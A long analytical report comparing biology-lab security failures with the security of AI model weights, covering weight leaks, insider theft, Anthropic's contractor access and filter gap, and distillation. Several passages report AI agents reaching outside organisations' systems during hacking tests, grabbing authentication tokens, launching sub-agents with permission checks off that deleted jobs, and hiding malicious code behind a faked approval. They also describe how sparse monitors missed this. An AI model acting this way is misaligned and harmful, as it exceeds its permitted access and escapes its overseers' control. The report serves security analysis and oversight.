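| Failure | What it exposed | What failed | How it came to light | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
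| LLaMA leak, 2023 | Weights | Limited sharing with researchers | The weights appeared online | Permanent |
| Mistral leak, 2024 | Weights | Limited sharing with partner companies | The weights appeared online | Permanent |
| Google engineer, 2022–2023 | Chip and data-centre secrets | Monitoring of uploads; badge checks | Google heard about his talk in Beijing | About 19 months |
| Anthropic's filter gap, 2025–2026 | Models without biological filters | One setting that disabled filters and logging | Anthropic's own report | 11 months |
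| Anthropic contractor key, 2026 | Use of restricted models | A platform for outside contractors | An outside tip | Several weeks |
| OpenAI tests, 2026 | Other companies' systems | The test boundary; internal escalation | Another company detected an intrusion | About seven weeks after the first internal sign |
| Anthropic tests, 2026 | Other organisations' systems | The test boundary; partial monitoring | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | About three months |
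| Distillation by Chinese companies | Model capabilities | Checks on customers | Warnings from companies and the US government | Almost two years by September 2026 |

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

Both weight leaks began with copies the developer had chosen to share. In 2023 Meta planned to release its LLaMA model gradually to researchers and partners, but it appeared on the message board 4chan a week after the announcement, according to Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish. In January 2024 a 70-billion-parameter Mistral model leaked. Mistral had given the full model to a few companies developing products with it, and an employee of one of them reportedly passed it on.

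A limit on outbound data from the developer's network would not have prevented either leak, because each developer had already allowed the weights to leave. The weights were also small by current standards. At two bytes per parameter, the Mistral model takes up 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 19 minutes.

A developer can avoid this risk by letting outsiders send questions to the model without giving them the weights. Volkov and colleagues accepted that this works against leaks but thought it too restrictive for safety auditors, who may need to examine a model's internal workings. They suggested letting auditors use the weights in guarded rooms where phones and drives are banned, or on laptops with no ports. A company that refuses all such access protects its weights but gets weaker outside testing.

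No theft of frontier weights appears to have been publicly confirmed since the Mistral leak, but that is weak evidence that none has happened. The two leaks became known because somebody published the files, whereas a spy or a rival company would keep a stolen copy secret.

The record is also short. If five companies have held frontier weights for three years, that is 15 company-years. By the same calculation as for the labs' record of zero thefts, zero thefts in that time would be compatible with a true rate of up to just under 20% per company per year, even if the companies detected and announced every theft. If they detected and announced only half, the upper limit would rise to about 36%.

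### Linwei Ding and Google's data-centre secrets

The most detailed insider case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. The jury found that he stole trade secrets about the chips, networking hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train and run large models, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Ding did not take weights, but such secrets would be useful to someone who had stolen weights and needed the computing power to run them.

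Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than two thousand pages from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. The transfers may have looked ordinary because they went to another Google service. Meanwhile he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and founded another. In December 2023 he downloaded the files to his own computer, and he resigned on 26 December.

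Three days after Ding resigned, Google learned by accident that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). Google then suspended his network access, locked his laptop and searched his network history, where it found the uploads, the first of which were about 19 months old. Google did detect the theft, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* reports, but only after Ding had taken everything he wanted. The evidence had been in Google's logs all along, just as it had been in the door records at Fort Detrick.

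The investigation also exposed a badge failure. Google had guards, cameras on most building entrances and a rule that employees badge in, according to the Justice Department's 2024 indictment. But surveillance footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December 2023, which made Ding appear to be in his US office while he was in China. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024). Apparently nobody compared the footage with the badge records until there was another reason to suspect him.

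In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of espionage, finding too little evidence that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government (MLex, 2026, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*). The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

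The acquittal matters for claims about Chinese state espionage, but much less for judging Google's controls, because Ding, an employee, moved confidential files out for about a year regardless of whom he meant to help. He was also an unusually careless thief who promoted his new company at a conference under his own name. Someone who stayed quiet might never have come to trial, so court records probably overrepresent careless insiders.

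### The contractor key

Anthropic uses outside vendors whose workers label data and give feedback on its models. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few of these workers had exploited a flaw in their work platform. They had obtained an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model, and used it to access models outside their assigned work.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) says that contractors had a route to Anthropic's models that stayed open for several weeks. For roughly two of those weeks, it led to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release. The model was running without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not reach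 weights, customer data or Anthropic's core network.

Anthropic responded quickly, but its own monitoring had not alerted it to the access. According to ai.rud.is, the access came through a vendor environment separate from the service ordinary customers use. A company can protect very well the systems that store its weights and still leave a less secure route to the model itself.

Press reports from the same month probably describe the same event. Members of a private group on the chat service Discord had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. They got in partly through the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic said at the time that it had no sign of activity beyond the vendor's environment. The month, the model and the involvement of contractors match, but Anthropic's later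 account describes a key obtained through a software flaw, while the press described a contractor's credentials.

Anthropic could cancel the key, but it could not have disabled a stolen copy of the weights. It could not recover any answers that the contractors had saved. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the biological risk low, and thezvi agreed but worried more that someone might have used the answers to train another model.

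### Eleven months without biological filters

The August report also disclosed a much larger gap on the human feedback platforms that contractors used. In May 2025 Anthropic released its first models with filters designed to stop them from helping anyone make a biological weapon, but until April 2026 those filters did not run on any traffic from these platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

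The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It turned off the filters and also stopped the system from recording which exchanges they would have flagged. A reviewer checking the record of flags would therefore have found nothing alarming.

Vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the workers. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors. Its February risk report, published while the gap was still open, did not cover these platforms. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

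Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could look for misuse afterwards. It had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything people had typed during those months and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems.
- 378 came from contractors whom Anthropic had asked to test its safeguards by attempting misuse.
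- 62 had no such explanation.

Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 of the authorised tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

This is reasonable evidence that flagrant misuse was rare, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having recognised the dangerous conversations, because staff read only 92 transcripts. Anthropic was also reassured that most conversations were short. However, the 50,000 people had 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,700 each, so someone could have spread a long project over many short conversations. Most of that traffic was presumably ordinary paid work.

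Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", as quoted by The Next Web. That inference is sound because, if a safeguard and the record of its operation depend on the same setting, nobody can tell from the record that the safeguard is off.

### Test environments with open boundaries

Developers test a model's hacking ability in an environment that is supposed to be closed off from the internet. In the summer of 2026, several companies disclosed that models had reached the systems of outside organisations during testing.

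Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July that it had detected an intrusion. Days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an executive at the cloud provider Modal Labs confirmed the incident had also affected an account there. According to OpenAI's technical report, as cited by US Representative Greg Casar (2026) in a letter to Anthropic, a team inside OpenAI had noticed a warning sign in late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement, but nobody escalated it.

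OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic started on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents a week later. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. *Enda en KI-modell hacket utenfor testmiljøet* (Mehammer, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar incident in August.

Anthropic's three incidents happened because someone had mistakenly left the internet connection open in a test environment run by an outside firm. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the correct configuration of that environment. It had no established process for checking that the environment was cut off from the internet. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it ran automated checks on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

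Sampling can miss rare events almost completely. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitors checked only 0.2% of the category of traffic that included the incidents. If a test involves *m* requests and the monitor samples each independently at that rate, the chance that it checks at least one is 1 − 0.998^*m*. This is about 18% for 100 requests and 50% for about 350. The monitor would still have to recognise that a sampled request was a problem.

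Anthropic argued that its internal security did not contribute, because the incidents happened in another firm's environment. The mistake did occur there, but the models belonged to Anthropic, which had agreed to let the firm test them with some safeguards removed. Anthropic has since asked such testers to verify the boundary before every evaluation and to monitor tests continuously.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August, from its own test of an Anthropic model. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, so the lapse was in supervision rather than in how the boundary was configured.

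Casar complained that Anthropic had refused to release its logs and had not said whether the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR, which may answer that complaint. Casar also wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism is well supported, since Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's announcement.

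These incidents are relevant to weight security mainly because several organisations trusted a boundary without checking it. Egress limits and blocks on outbound traffic are also settings, and someone has to verify that they are still on. Otherwise, the incidents are weaker evidence about weight security than their prominence suggests. A test environment needs only a connection for sending requests to the model, so the weights can stay elsewhere, and an open boundary around the test environment does not by itself expose them.

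### Distillation through paid access

A rival can obtain some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by sending the model many requests and training its own model to produce similar answers. The technique is called distillation, and much of its use is legitimate. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) pointed out that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way from larger ones, and that academics often distil commercial models for research.

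On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distillation on a much larger scale. They said the companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. MeriTalk reported that the targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware.

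The White House had made a similar accusation in April. Its memo described proxy accounts that helped the users avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The September advisory also described systems that spread requests across accounts and platforms, according to CyberScoop. This defeats checks on individual customers, because each account may look like an ordinary paying user.

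Limits on outgoing data are little help against distillation. A billion tokens, at about four bytes each, is only 4 gigabytes, or 0.2% of a two-terabyte set of weights. A site that produces a million tokens a second for customers would send out that much in about 17 minutes of normal operation. Detecting distillation therefore depends on knowing who the customers are and noticing patterns across their accounts.

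The token count measures how much the companies collected, not how much their models improved. A distilled model imitates the original and may be considerably worse, whereas stolen weights are an exact copy. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful only if the attacker obtains at least about 10,000 transcripts and a model trained on them improves at high-risk tasks such as coding, hacking or biology.

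Anthropic tried to make the transcripts less useful by showing customers summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the original text. To test this, it trained models on the resulting transcripts. Those models gained clearly less at coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone deliberately trying to get around them.

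Distillation is a security failure in a looser sense than the other cases, because nobody broke into a server and the developer sold the answers. The developer failed to control who bought them and for what purpose.

### Break-ins and hardware theft at data centres

None of these well-sourced incidents involved a break-in, badge failure or hardware theft at a data centre. The borrowed badge at Google comes closest, but it concerned an office. Taiwan has also detained an Nvidia employee in a chip-smuggling investigation, and a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro faces charges over exports to China, according to The Next Web. Those cases concern where equipment was sent rather than entry to a building where a frontier model was running.

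The lack of public reports is weak evidence that data centres are secure. California's reporting duty would not cover a failed break-in or most successful thefts. Europe's rules cover serious breaches, but companies report them to the AI Office, not the public. The data centre's operator may be a cloud provider with its own reputation to protect, and it may have no duty to tell anyone but the affected customer.

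An intrusion may also leave little evidence for a company to report. If a technician copies files to a portable drive, the theft is harder to notice than a missing server because the originals remain. Someone who enters on a colleague's badge is logged as that colleague. Google discovered its false badge records only because it was already investigating Ding. An audit like GAO's might reveal these lapses, but no such audit of an AI company appears to be public.

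## Which failure patterns carry over from labs to weights

There are no public audits of AI companies, so the record of lab failures is one of the few detailed guides to how security at these companies might fail. The record's usefulness depends on how pathogens differ from model weights, because some lab failures could only have happened with something physical.

### How weights differ from pathogens

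A thief can copy weights without removing the original, just as someone can take a drop from a tube of anthrax without changing the number of tubes. The anthrax thief then has to keep the bacteria alive and grow more, but the weight thief has a complete copy at once and can use it as soon as they have enough computers. Half a terabyte of weights would fit in the memory of one server with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips. Few amateurs own such a server, but many companies do. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a thief could strip out a stolen model's safeguards and redistribute the model at scale.

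A lab thief must also come to the building, which narrows the list of suspects and exposes the thief to arrest. A remote attacker can work from another country and try again after each failure. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts, more than most burglars get, would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Most pathogens exist outside labs, so stopping a lab theft leaves other sources open. The Ames strain of anthrax came from a cow, and the mpox tubes at Detroit airport came from a trip to study an outbreak. Smallpox is an exception because it no longer circulates in nature. The weights of an unreleased model exist only where the developer, or someone the developer trusted, has put them, so good security at one company can keep that model from everyone else.

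Weights also go out of date. The LLaMA weights that leaked in 2023 are far behind current models, and a company needs to guard a model only until equally capable ones are freely available. Anthrax spores are as dangerous now as they were in 2001, so a lab has to guard them for as long as it keeps them.

Model weights are harder to smuggle out than a pathogen sample, because a tube fits in a pocket while terabytes take time to send. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. The paper adds that companies could set tighter caps by compressing the text they send to customers, since text generally compresses better than weights. But thieves can compress the weights too, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimated that compression designed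 for theft could cut the time needed to send stolen weights from months to days, though its main tests used models far smaller than today's frontier ones.

None of these differences changes how employees, managers and inspectors behave at work, and most of the lab failures began with their behaviour.

### The six patterns and their verdicts

In the table below, "strong" means that the mechanism behind the lab failure also exists at AI companies and documented AI evidence fits it. "Partial" means that the mechanism exists but works differently in software, or that the AI evidence is limited. "Weak" would mean that the failure depended on something physical that a thief of weights can usually bypass. None of the six patterns is rated weak, but an inadequate perimeter fence would be, because a remote attacker never reaches it.

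| Pattern | Shared mechanism | Counterpart for weights | AI evidence so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written security plans | An organisation sets its own standard and nobody requires more | Companies' safety frameworks | Anthropic's plan excludes insiders with access to weight systems | Strong |
| Poor door discipline | A control slows honest people down, so they get round it | A shared badge, password or key | The badge a colleague scanned for Linwei Ding; the contractor's credentials that led to Mythos Preview | Partial |
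| Authorised insiders | An access check cannot tell proper use from misuse | Staff or partners who may read the weights | Ding's uploads; the Mistral leak | Strong |
| Slow removal of access | Managers wait for proof, and nobody owns the decision | Accounts and logins left active | No public case of a suspected employee who kept access | Partial |
| Uncounted copies and trusted labels | Inventories list only what staff record; people rely on a label without checking it | Forgotten checkpoints and retired disks; settings such as "internal use" | No public case for copies; Anthropic's filter gap and open test environments for labels | Partial for copies, strong for labels |
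| Inspections that miss | Checkers look where they expect problems | Sampled logs and internal reviews | Anthropic's test incidents, unnoticed for about three months | Strong |

### Plans and inspections

The two BSL-4 labs with weak perimeters had security plans that the CDC had approved, so their managers saw little reason to do more. AI companies write their own frameworks, and most do not need a regulator's approval. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which graded these documents, quotes one company's promise to harden the security of its weights "if and when" it sees evidence that its models have become proficient in certain dangerous areas. That framework scored zero for measurable security thresholds because it had none. Under such a promise, the timing of stronger protection depends on the company's own tests, so protection will be late if the tests are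 late or miss a capability.

AI companies have a commercial motive for security that the labs lacked. A lab can usually replace a stolen vial cheaply, while stolen weights could give a rival the benefit of hundreds of millions of dollars of training. This should make companies careful about theft by competitors, but it gives them less reason to spend money on preventing harm to others, such as victims of a cyberattack carried out with a stolen model, because the company would bear only part of that harm. The pattern still holds, but AI companies probably start with better security than Georgia State had with its open loading dock.

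Like biology labs, AI companies inspect themselves, but no outside body routinely inspects them yet. When the labs inspected themselves, they missed most of the problem areas that federal inspectors found.

Anthropic's review of its hacking tests is a comparable case. The three incidents it reported in July involved six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which raised the total number of incidents to four, all in environments that one outside partner had built.

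Anthropic argues, partly on the basis of its monitoring, that it would notice dangerous behaviour by its models. thezvi doubted this because these incidents went unnoticed for so long, and an outside test supports the doubt. According to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Outsiders also found faults at the labs that the labs themselves had missed.

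### People with access

Staff in the CDC's Building 18 left doors unbolted because bolting them was extra work. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge as a favour was similarly casual about access controls. In the Mythos Preview case, the group needed more than a contractor's credentials. According to Fortune (2026), it also guessed where to find the model, using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI models. A held door usually lets someone into one building, whereas here a leak from one firm made another firm's credentials more useful.

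Software makes this pattern less frequent but potentially more damaging. A server can check every request, refuse an unknown laptop and end a login after an hour, so a borrowed password should let people in less often than a propped door does. But when the password works, it can admit people from anywhere, and the log will record all of them under the owner's name. Neither the badge nor the contractor's credentials gave anyone access to weights, which is another reason for a partial verdict.

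Insider threats are the lab failure pattern that carries over most closely to model weights. Bruce Ivins had badge access to the lab, and Ding's account had permission to read the files he copied. Both left records that nobody examined in time. The Mistral leak shows that a partner's employee can also be an insider threat.

An insider at an AI company also needs less skill. Whoever made the anthrax powder had to know how to grow and prepare spores, but an engineer with approved access to weights needs only a way to get a file out. Almost everyone with access could therefore steal the weights if the other controls failed.

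The pattern may apply even more to research secrets, the kind of material Ding took. RAND judged them harder to protect than weights because they are distributed rather than held in a few files. The lab record shows a route an insider can take, but it doesn't help estimate how often this will happen, because it has only one notorious case in decades and that case never went to trial.

It is harder to judge whether slow removal of access carries over, because the AI companies have so far acted quickly once they knew of a problem, as Google did with Ding and Anthropic did with the contractor key. In Winnipeg, the agency delayed for a long time even after it became suspicious.

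But the companies faced easy decisions. Ding had already resigned, and cancelling a misused key does a company no harm. The decision would be harder if the person under suspicion were a senior researcher with an ambiguous explanation, and a training run in progress depended on them. No public AI case resembles that. At OpenAI, nobody escalated an early warning about the company's test models, which suggests that AI companies can also leave nobody responsible for a concern, although no employee was under suspicion in that case.

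### Copies and labels

Labs accumulate vials over decades, but an AI company can produce as many copies of its model weights in three months. If it saved a checkpoint every six hours during a 90-day training run, it would create 360 of them. It would probably delete most. Cloud storage costs roughly $20 per terabyte per month, so a forgotten two-terabyte copy would add about $40 to the monthly bill, too little to stand out.

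A company can search for copies of its model weights much more easily than Fort Detrick could search its freezers, which took 16 weeks. Software can scan every connected disk for large files or files that match known weights. It will not find an unplugged disk in a drawer, and it may miss a compressed or encrypted copy. No public case links a forgotten checkpoint or a retired disk to a theft of frontier weights. An old checkpoint also loses value as models improve, while some of the forgotten smallpox at NIH was still alive.

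Labeling failures carry over better. At Dugway, once anthrax was certified dead, no later controls applied to it. At Anthropic, a setting meant for internal use turned off the biological filters and the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic explained that the models in the hacking tests were told they had no internet connection. Staff relied on the same incorrect description.

The same thing could happen to weights under any framework that matches protection to a model's assessed danger, as Google DeepMind's does. If testers underestimated how dangerous a model was, its weights would get weaker protection than they needed, and employees could then follow every rule without noticing the mistake.

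### What the lab record cannot predict

None of the lab cases involved a foreign agency breaking in over a network. Investigators in Winnipeg worried about ties to China, but the suspected routes were trusted staff, visitors and an approved shipment. The lab cases therefore provide almost no evidence about the attackers that worry AI companies most. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* describes the strongest of these attackers as having expertise years ahead of the public state of the art.

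Estimates of how well companies would resist such attackers are mostly informed guesses, and biology-lab statistics can't improve them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, placed most of them between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but acknowledged that no company states this publicly. The December 2026 ratings were similar for OpenAI and Anthropic. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the estimates may draw on the same private conversations.

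The attackers who target model weights are also changing faster than lab burglars did. Anthropic (2026) reported that people who use AI in cyberattacks can work faster and across more of a target's systems, with fewer resources. If ten people can now do what once took fifty, a company's defences against them may weaken even if no one there makes a mistake.

The comparison also doesn't cover software suppliers well. Labs depend on suppliers for equipment such as freezers and gloves, but a faulty freezer doesn't transfer its contents to an outsider. AI companies run code from many outside projects, and a malicious change to one of them could run on the same systems as the weights. The closest lab example is the unsupported access-control system at Fort Detrick, where inspectors feared a breakdown rather than sabotage.

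One of the UK AI Security Institute's tests shows how such an attack might begin. According to ai.rud.is, an AI agent chose an open-source project (the wrong one for its purpose), hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to fake someone else's approval of the change. A lab's two-person rule assumes that two people are present, but online one attacker can control both accounts.

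AI agents can also hold credentials. Labs clear people for access, then watch them for signs of trouble. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic on a model's "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" (digital passes that grant access to other systems) during internal use.

In another case that ai.rud.is recounts, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the extra agents, so Anthropic discovered the problem from the missing jobs. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

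This resembles the insider pattern, since an authorised user did something nobody was watching. But the usual checks on insiders suit agents poorly. An agent has no criminal record to search and no normal working hours to depart from, and it can start a dozen helpers before a manager has read an alert.

Agents are easier to assess than scientists in one respect, because a company can give the same agent the same temptation many times, which nobody could have done with Ivins. The UK institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs (8%) a model acted against real targets on the internet. But an agent may behave differently once the task and the access are real.

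### Earlier comparisons and their critics

In *Catching bugs*, the fullest earlier comparison, Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023) asked whether the Federal Select Agent Program could be a model for licensing AI developers. The program interested them because it regulates research as well as finished products. A pathogen can be stolen while scientists are still studying it, and a model can be stolen before its developer releases it.

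They thought the program had reduced risk because it had suspended or revoked ten registrations by 2016 and refused some dangerous experiments. From 2014 to 2021, labs submitted 113 requests for possibly restricted experiments. Twenty met the definition of a restricted experiment, and the program refused eight. Three former CDC officials they interviewed all considered registration effective.

These figures show that the regulator sometimes withholds or withdraws permission, and there is no comparable evidence for AI companies. They are weaker evidence about theft. Ten suspensions or revocations among about 300 labs over 14 years is about one for every 420 lab-years. That rate could mean that most labs followed the rules or that inspectors missed many violations. The three officials had also worked with the program.

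Anderson-Samways and Acharya were more critical of how the program handles new dangers. Its checklists work well for pathogens with known precautions, but poorly for engineered pathogens that nobody has yet assessed. The government also wrote most of the rules in response to terrorist incidents. Both problems would be worse for AI, where a list of required software controls could be out of date within a year. They also doubted that a government could hire enough AI experts as inspectors, given what companies pay.

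GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* proposes a register of incidents and near misses that builds on select agent reporting. The register is meant for AI tools used in biology, so it might not record a theft of weights. Volkov and colleagues drew instead on nuclear energy, aerospace and intelligence work in proposing that auditors examine models in guarded rooms.

Comparisons of this kind have limits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. It found the analogy useful for framing problems, warning against policies that had failed and widening the range of ideas people would consider, but it did not list forecasting as a use. Comparing one mechanism at a time, as in the table above, requires fewer similarities between the two fields than treating AI as a whole like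 biology.

The sharpest criticism comes from a virologist, Rasmussen (2026), whose *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* retells that year's AI incidents as a satire in which viruses keep escaping from rival labs and infecting hosts around the world, while the labs boast about how dangerous their next virus will be. A bystander asks with growing alarm why nobody is regulating the labs. Rasmussen argues that institutions, local authorities, national governments and sometimes international bodies regulate virology, while AI companies largely police themselves.

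American regulators have more power over high-containment labs than over AI developers. The CDC stopped select agent research at Fort Detrick for about four months in 2019 over containment breaches. No American regulator could suspend an AI developer's registration after the 2026 test incidents, because AI developers aren't registered.

But her picture of virology is too flattering. She writes that virologists do not take catastrophic risks and are not allowed to, yet Dugway, a registered lab, shipped live anthrax for about a decade. Regulated labs also still write their own security plans and inspect themselves between federal visits, so outside regulation adds to self-policing but does not replace it. Her satire is about escape, which is closer to biosafety than to theft, so a rule that prevented every incident in it might do little to protect weights.

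Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, compares the warnings about AI with earlier alarm over "gain-of-function" experiments, in which researchers alter pathogens in ways that can make them spread more easily or cause worse disease. He asks whether the predictions of doom are overblown. If they are, weights deserve less protection, and security on the scale of a smallpox lab would be a poor use of money. But an insider will still go unnoticed in access logs that nobody reads, however dangerous the model is.

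### Why lab failures are easier to see

Registered labs must report a theft or loss immediately. Many are public bodies, so auditors can visit them, legislators can summon their directors and journalists can request their emails. AI companies mostly choose what to disclose, so comparing the number of known failures at labs and companies would be misleading. If, hypothetically, half of serious failures at labs became public but only one in twenty at AI companies did, equal numbers of known cases would mean that the companies had ten times as many failures.

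The same bias distorts comparisons between AI companies. Anthropic appears in more of the known incidents than its rivals partly because it publishes more. thezvi credited it with revealing alarming facts it had no duty to disclose, assuming it was not leaving out the worst. The Next Web noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Ranking companies by known failures would mostly measure their candour, and would give less open companies a reason to stay quiet.

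Even Anthropic's record is incomplete. The company used one of its Claude models to check a draft of its August report against internal documents. According to The Next Web, the review included the objection that Anthropic had blacked out an entire incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but still withheld the incident. The Office of Representative Casar also lists questions about the hacking tests that Anthropic did not fully answer, including whether anyone had warned the company beforehand.

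The six patterns are subject to a different kind of selection. They come from labs that failed, and anyone who then looks for matching AI incidents will probably find some. A fairer test starts with AI failures and checks whether they fit the patterns. Of the eight best-documented AI failures, six fit at least one: the two weight leaks, Ding's thefts, the filter gap and the open test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. The contractor key fits only loosely, because it began with a software flaw. Distillation does not fit, because no lab sells millions of pathogen samples to anonymous customers. This is a good match overall, but the patterns are broad enough to make matching easy.

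Hidden failures cannot undo the strong verdicts, because those rest on public evidence. They matter more for verdicts that are partial because no case is known. A company could fix some problems without telling anyone, such as an employee who kept access too long or a checkpoint that nobody could account for. The verdicts on slow removal of access and uncounted copies are therefore the most likely to be too low.

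## Which controls held up and what they would do for weights

A control has held up only if it worked when a real lapse, an audit or an exercise tested it. The absence of incidents doesn't show whether an untested control works. By this standard, most of the lab controls with good evidence detect problems that have already arisen.

| Control | Clearest test | Result | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
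| Fixed external requirements | The 2008 check of five BSL-4 labs | The three labs under stricter outside rules had nearly all the perimeter controls | Thin |
| Layered barriers | Unlatched doors in the CDC's Building 18 | Nobody reported a theft, but nobody tested the inner layers | Thin |
| Two-person rule | Audits of US intelligence data centres | The rule was only partly in place | Thin |
| Access logs | The anthrax and Google investigations | The logs revealed suspicious activity long afterwards | Good for investigation, absent for prevention |
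| Inventory reconciliation | The Army's 2009 spot check at Fort Detrick | A wrong count led to 9,220 unlisted vials | Good for unlisted stock, absent for a stolen droplet |
| Continuing reliability assessment | Bruce Ivins's yearly medical forms | He left out his psychiatric history and kept his access | Absent |
| Outside inspection with power to stop work | Fort Detrick in 2019 | The CDC halted select agent research for about four months | Good for visible faults |
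| Protected reporting by staff | Two federal reporting systems | At most five reports a year | Thin |

### Controls that found problems

The 2019 suspension at Fort Detrick is the best evidence that inspectors can actually stop work, since even an Army institute had to comply. But the CDC used that power over biosafety breaches, and inspectors had missed Dugway's live anthrax for a decade. Who inspects also matters, and in 2009 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the military's own inspection teams generally had no microbiologist. The labs also did not share their inspection results, so one lab could not learn from another's mistakes.

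The National Research Council wanted regulators to stop requiring labs to count vials of living agents, because a thief can take a droplet without changing the count. It preferred a record of which agents a lab holds, where they are and who has access to them. Its reasoning about thieves is sound, but counting also helps labs find forgotten stock. The Army found the unlisted vials at Fort Detrick through a count, and under the Council's proposal those vials might still be in the freezers.

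Access logs helped investigators but did not warn anyone in time, and they are less useful to investigators if an insider can change them. The Defense Science Board warned that an insider who maintained a lab's access system might be able to let in unauthorised people and then alter the record. The Board did not have time to test this and recommended that government hackers try.

### Controls with little or no evidence

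GAO's audit of five BSL-4 labs suggests that outside rules get perimeter controls installed, at least at those labs. GAO recorded which controls each lab had, but not whether they worked. Fort Detrick was one of the three labs with a strong perimeter, and the unlisted vials were inside that perimeter at the time of the audit.

Experts also disagreed about whether the labs needed stricter rules. The microbiologist Richard Ebright told Katsnelson that letting labs design their own plans wasn't working and that only federal legislation would work. The Defense Science Board thought that GAO's list of controls took little account of the actual threat and that the CDC had "quite properly" approved labs with only three or four of them.

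There is no evidence that continuing reliability assessment works, partly because nobody can directly measure a fall in insider threats, as NSABB (2013) acknowledged. Failures are easier to see. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, describe Nidal Hasan, an Army psychiatrist who shot and killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. He had spent years defending suicide bombers in front of colleagues and supervisors, yet all his official evaluations were positive. Each base kept its own detailed personal files and destroyed them when an officer moved on. The Army had a system for assessing him, but the people running it had reasons not to use it, since removing him would have been laborious and the Army was short of people with his specialty.

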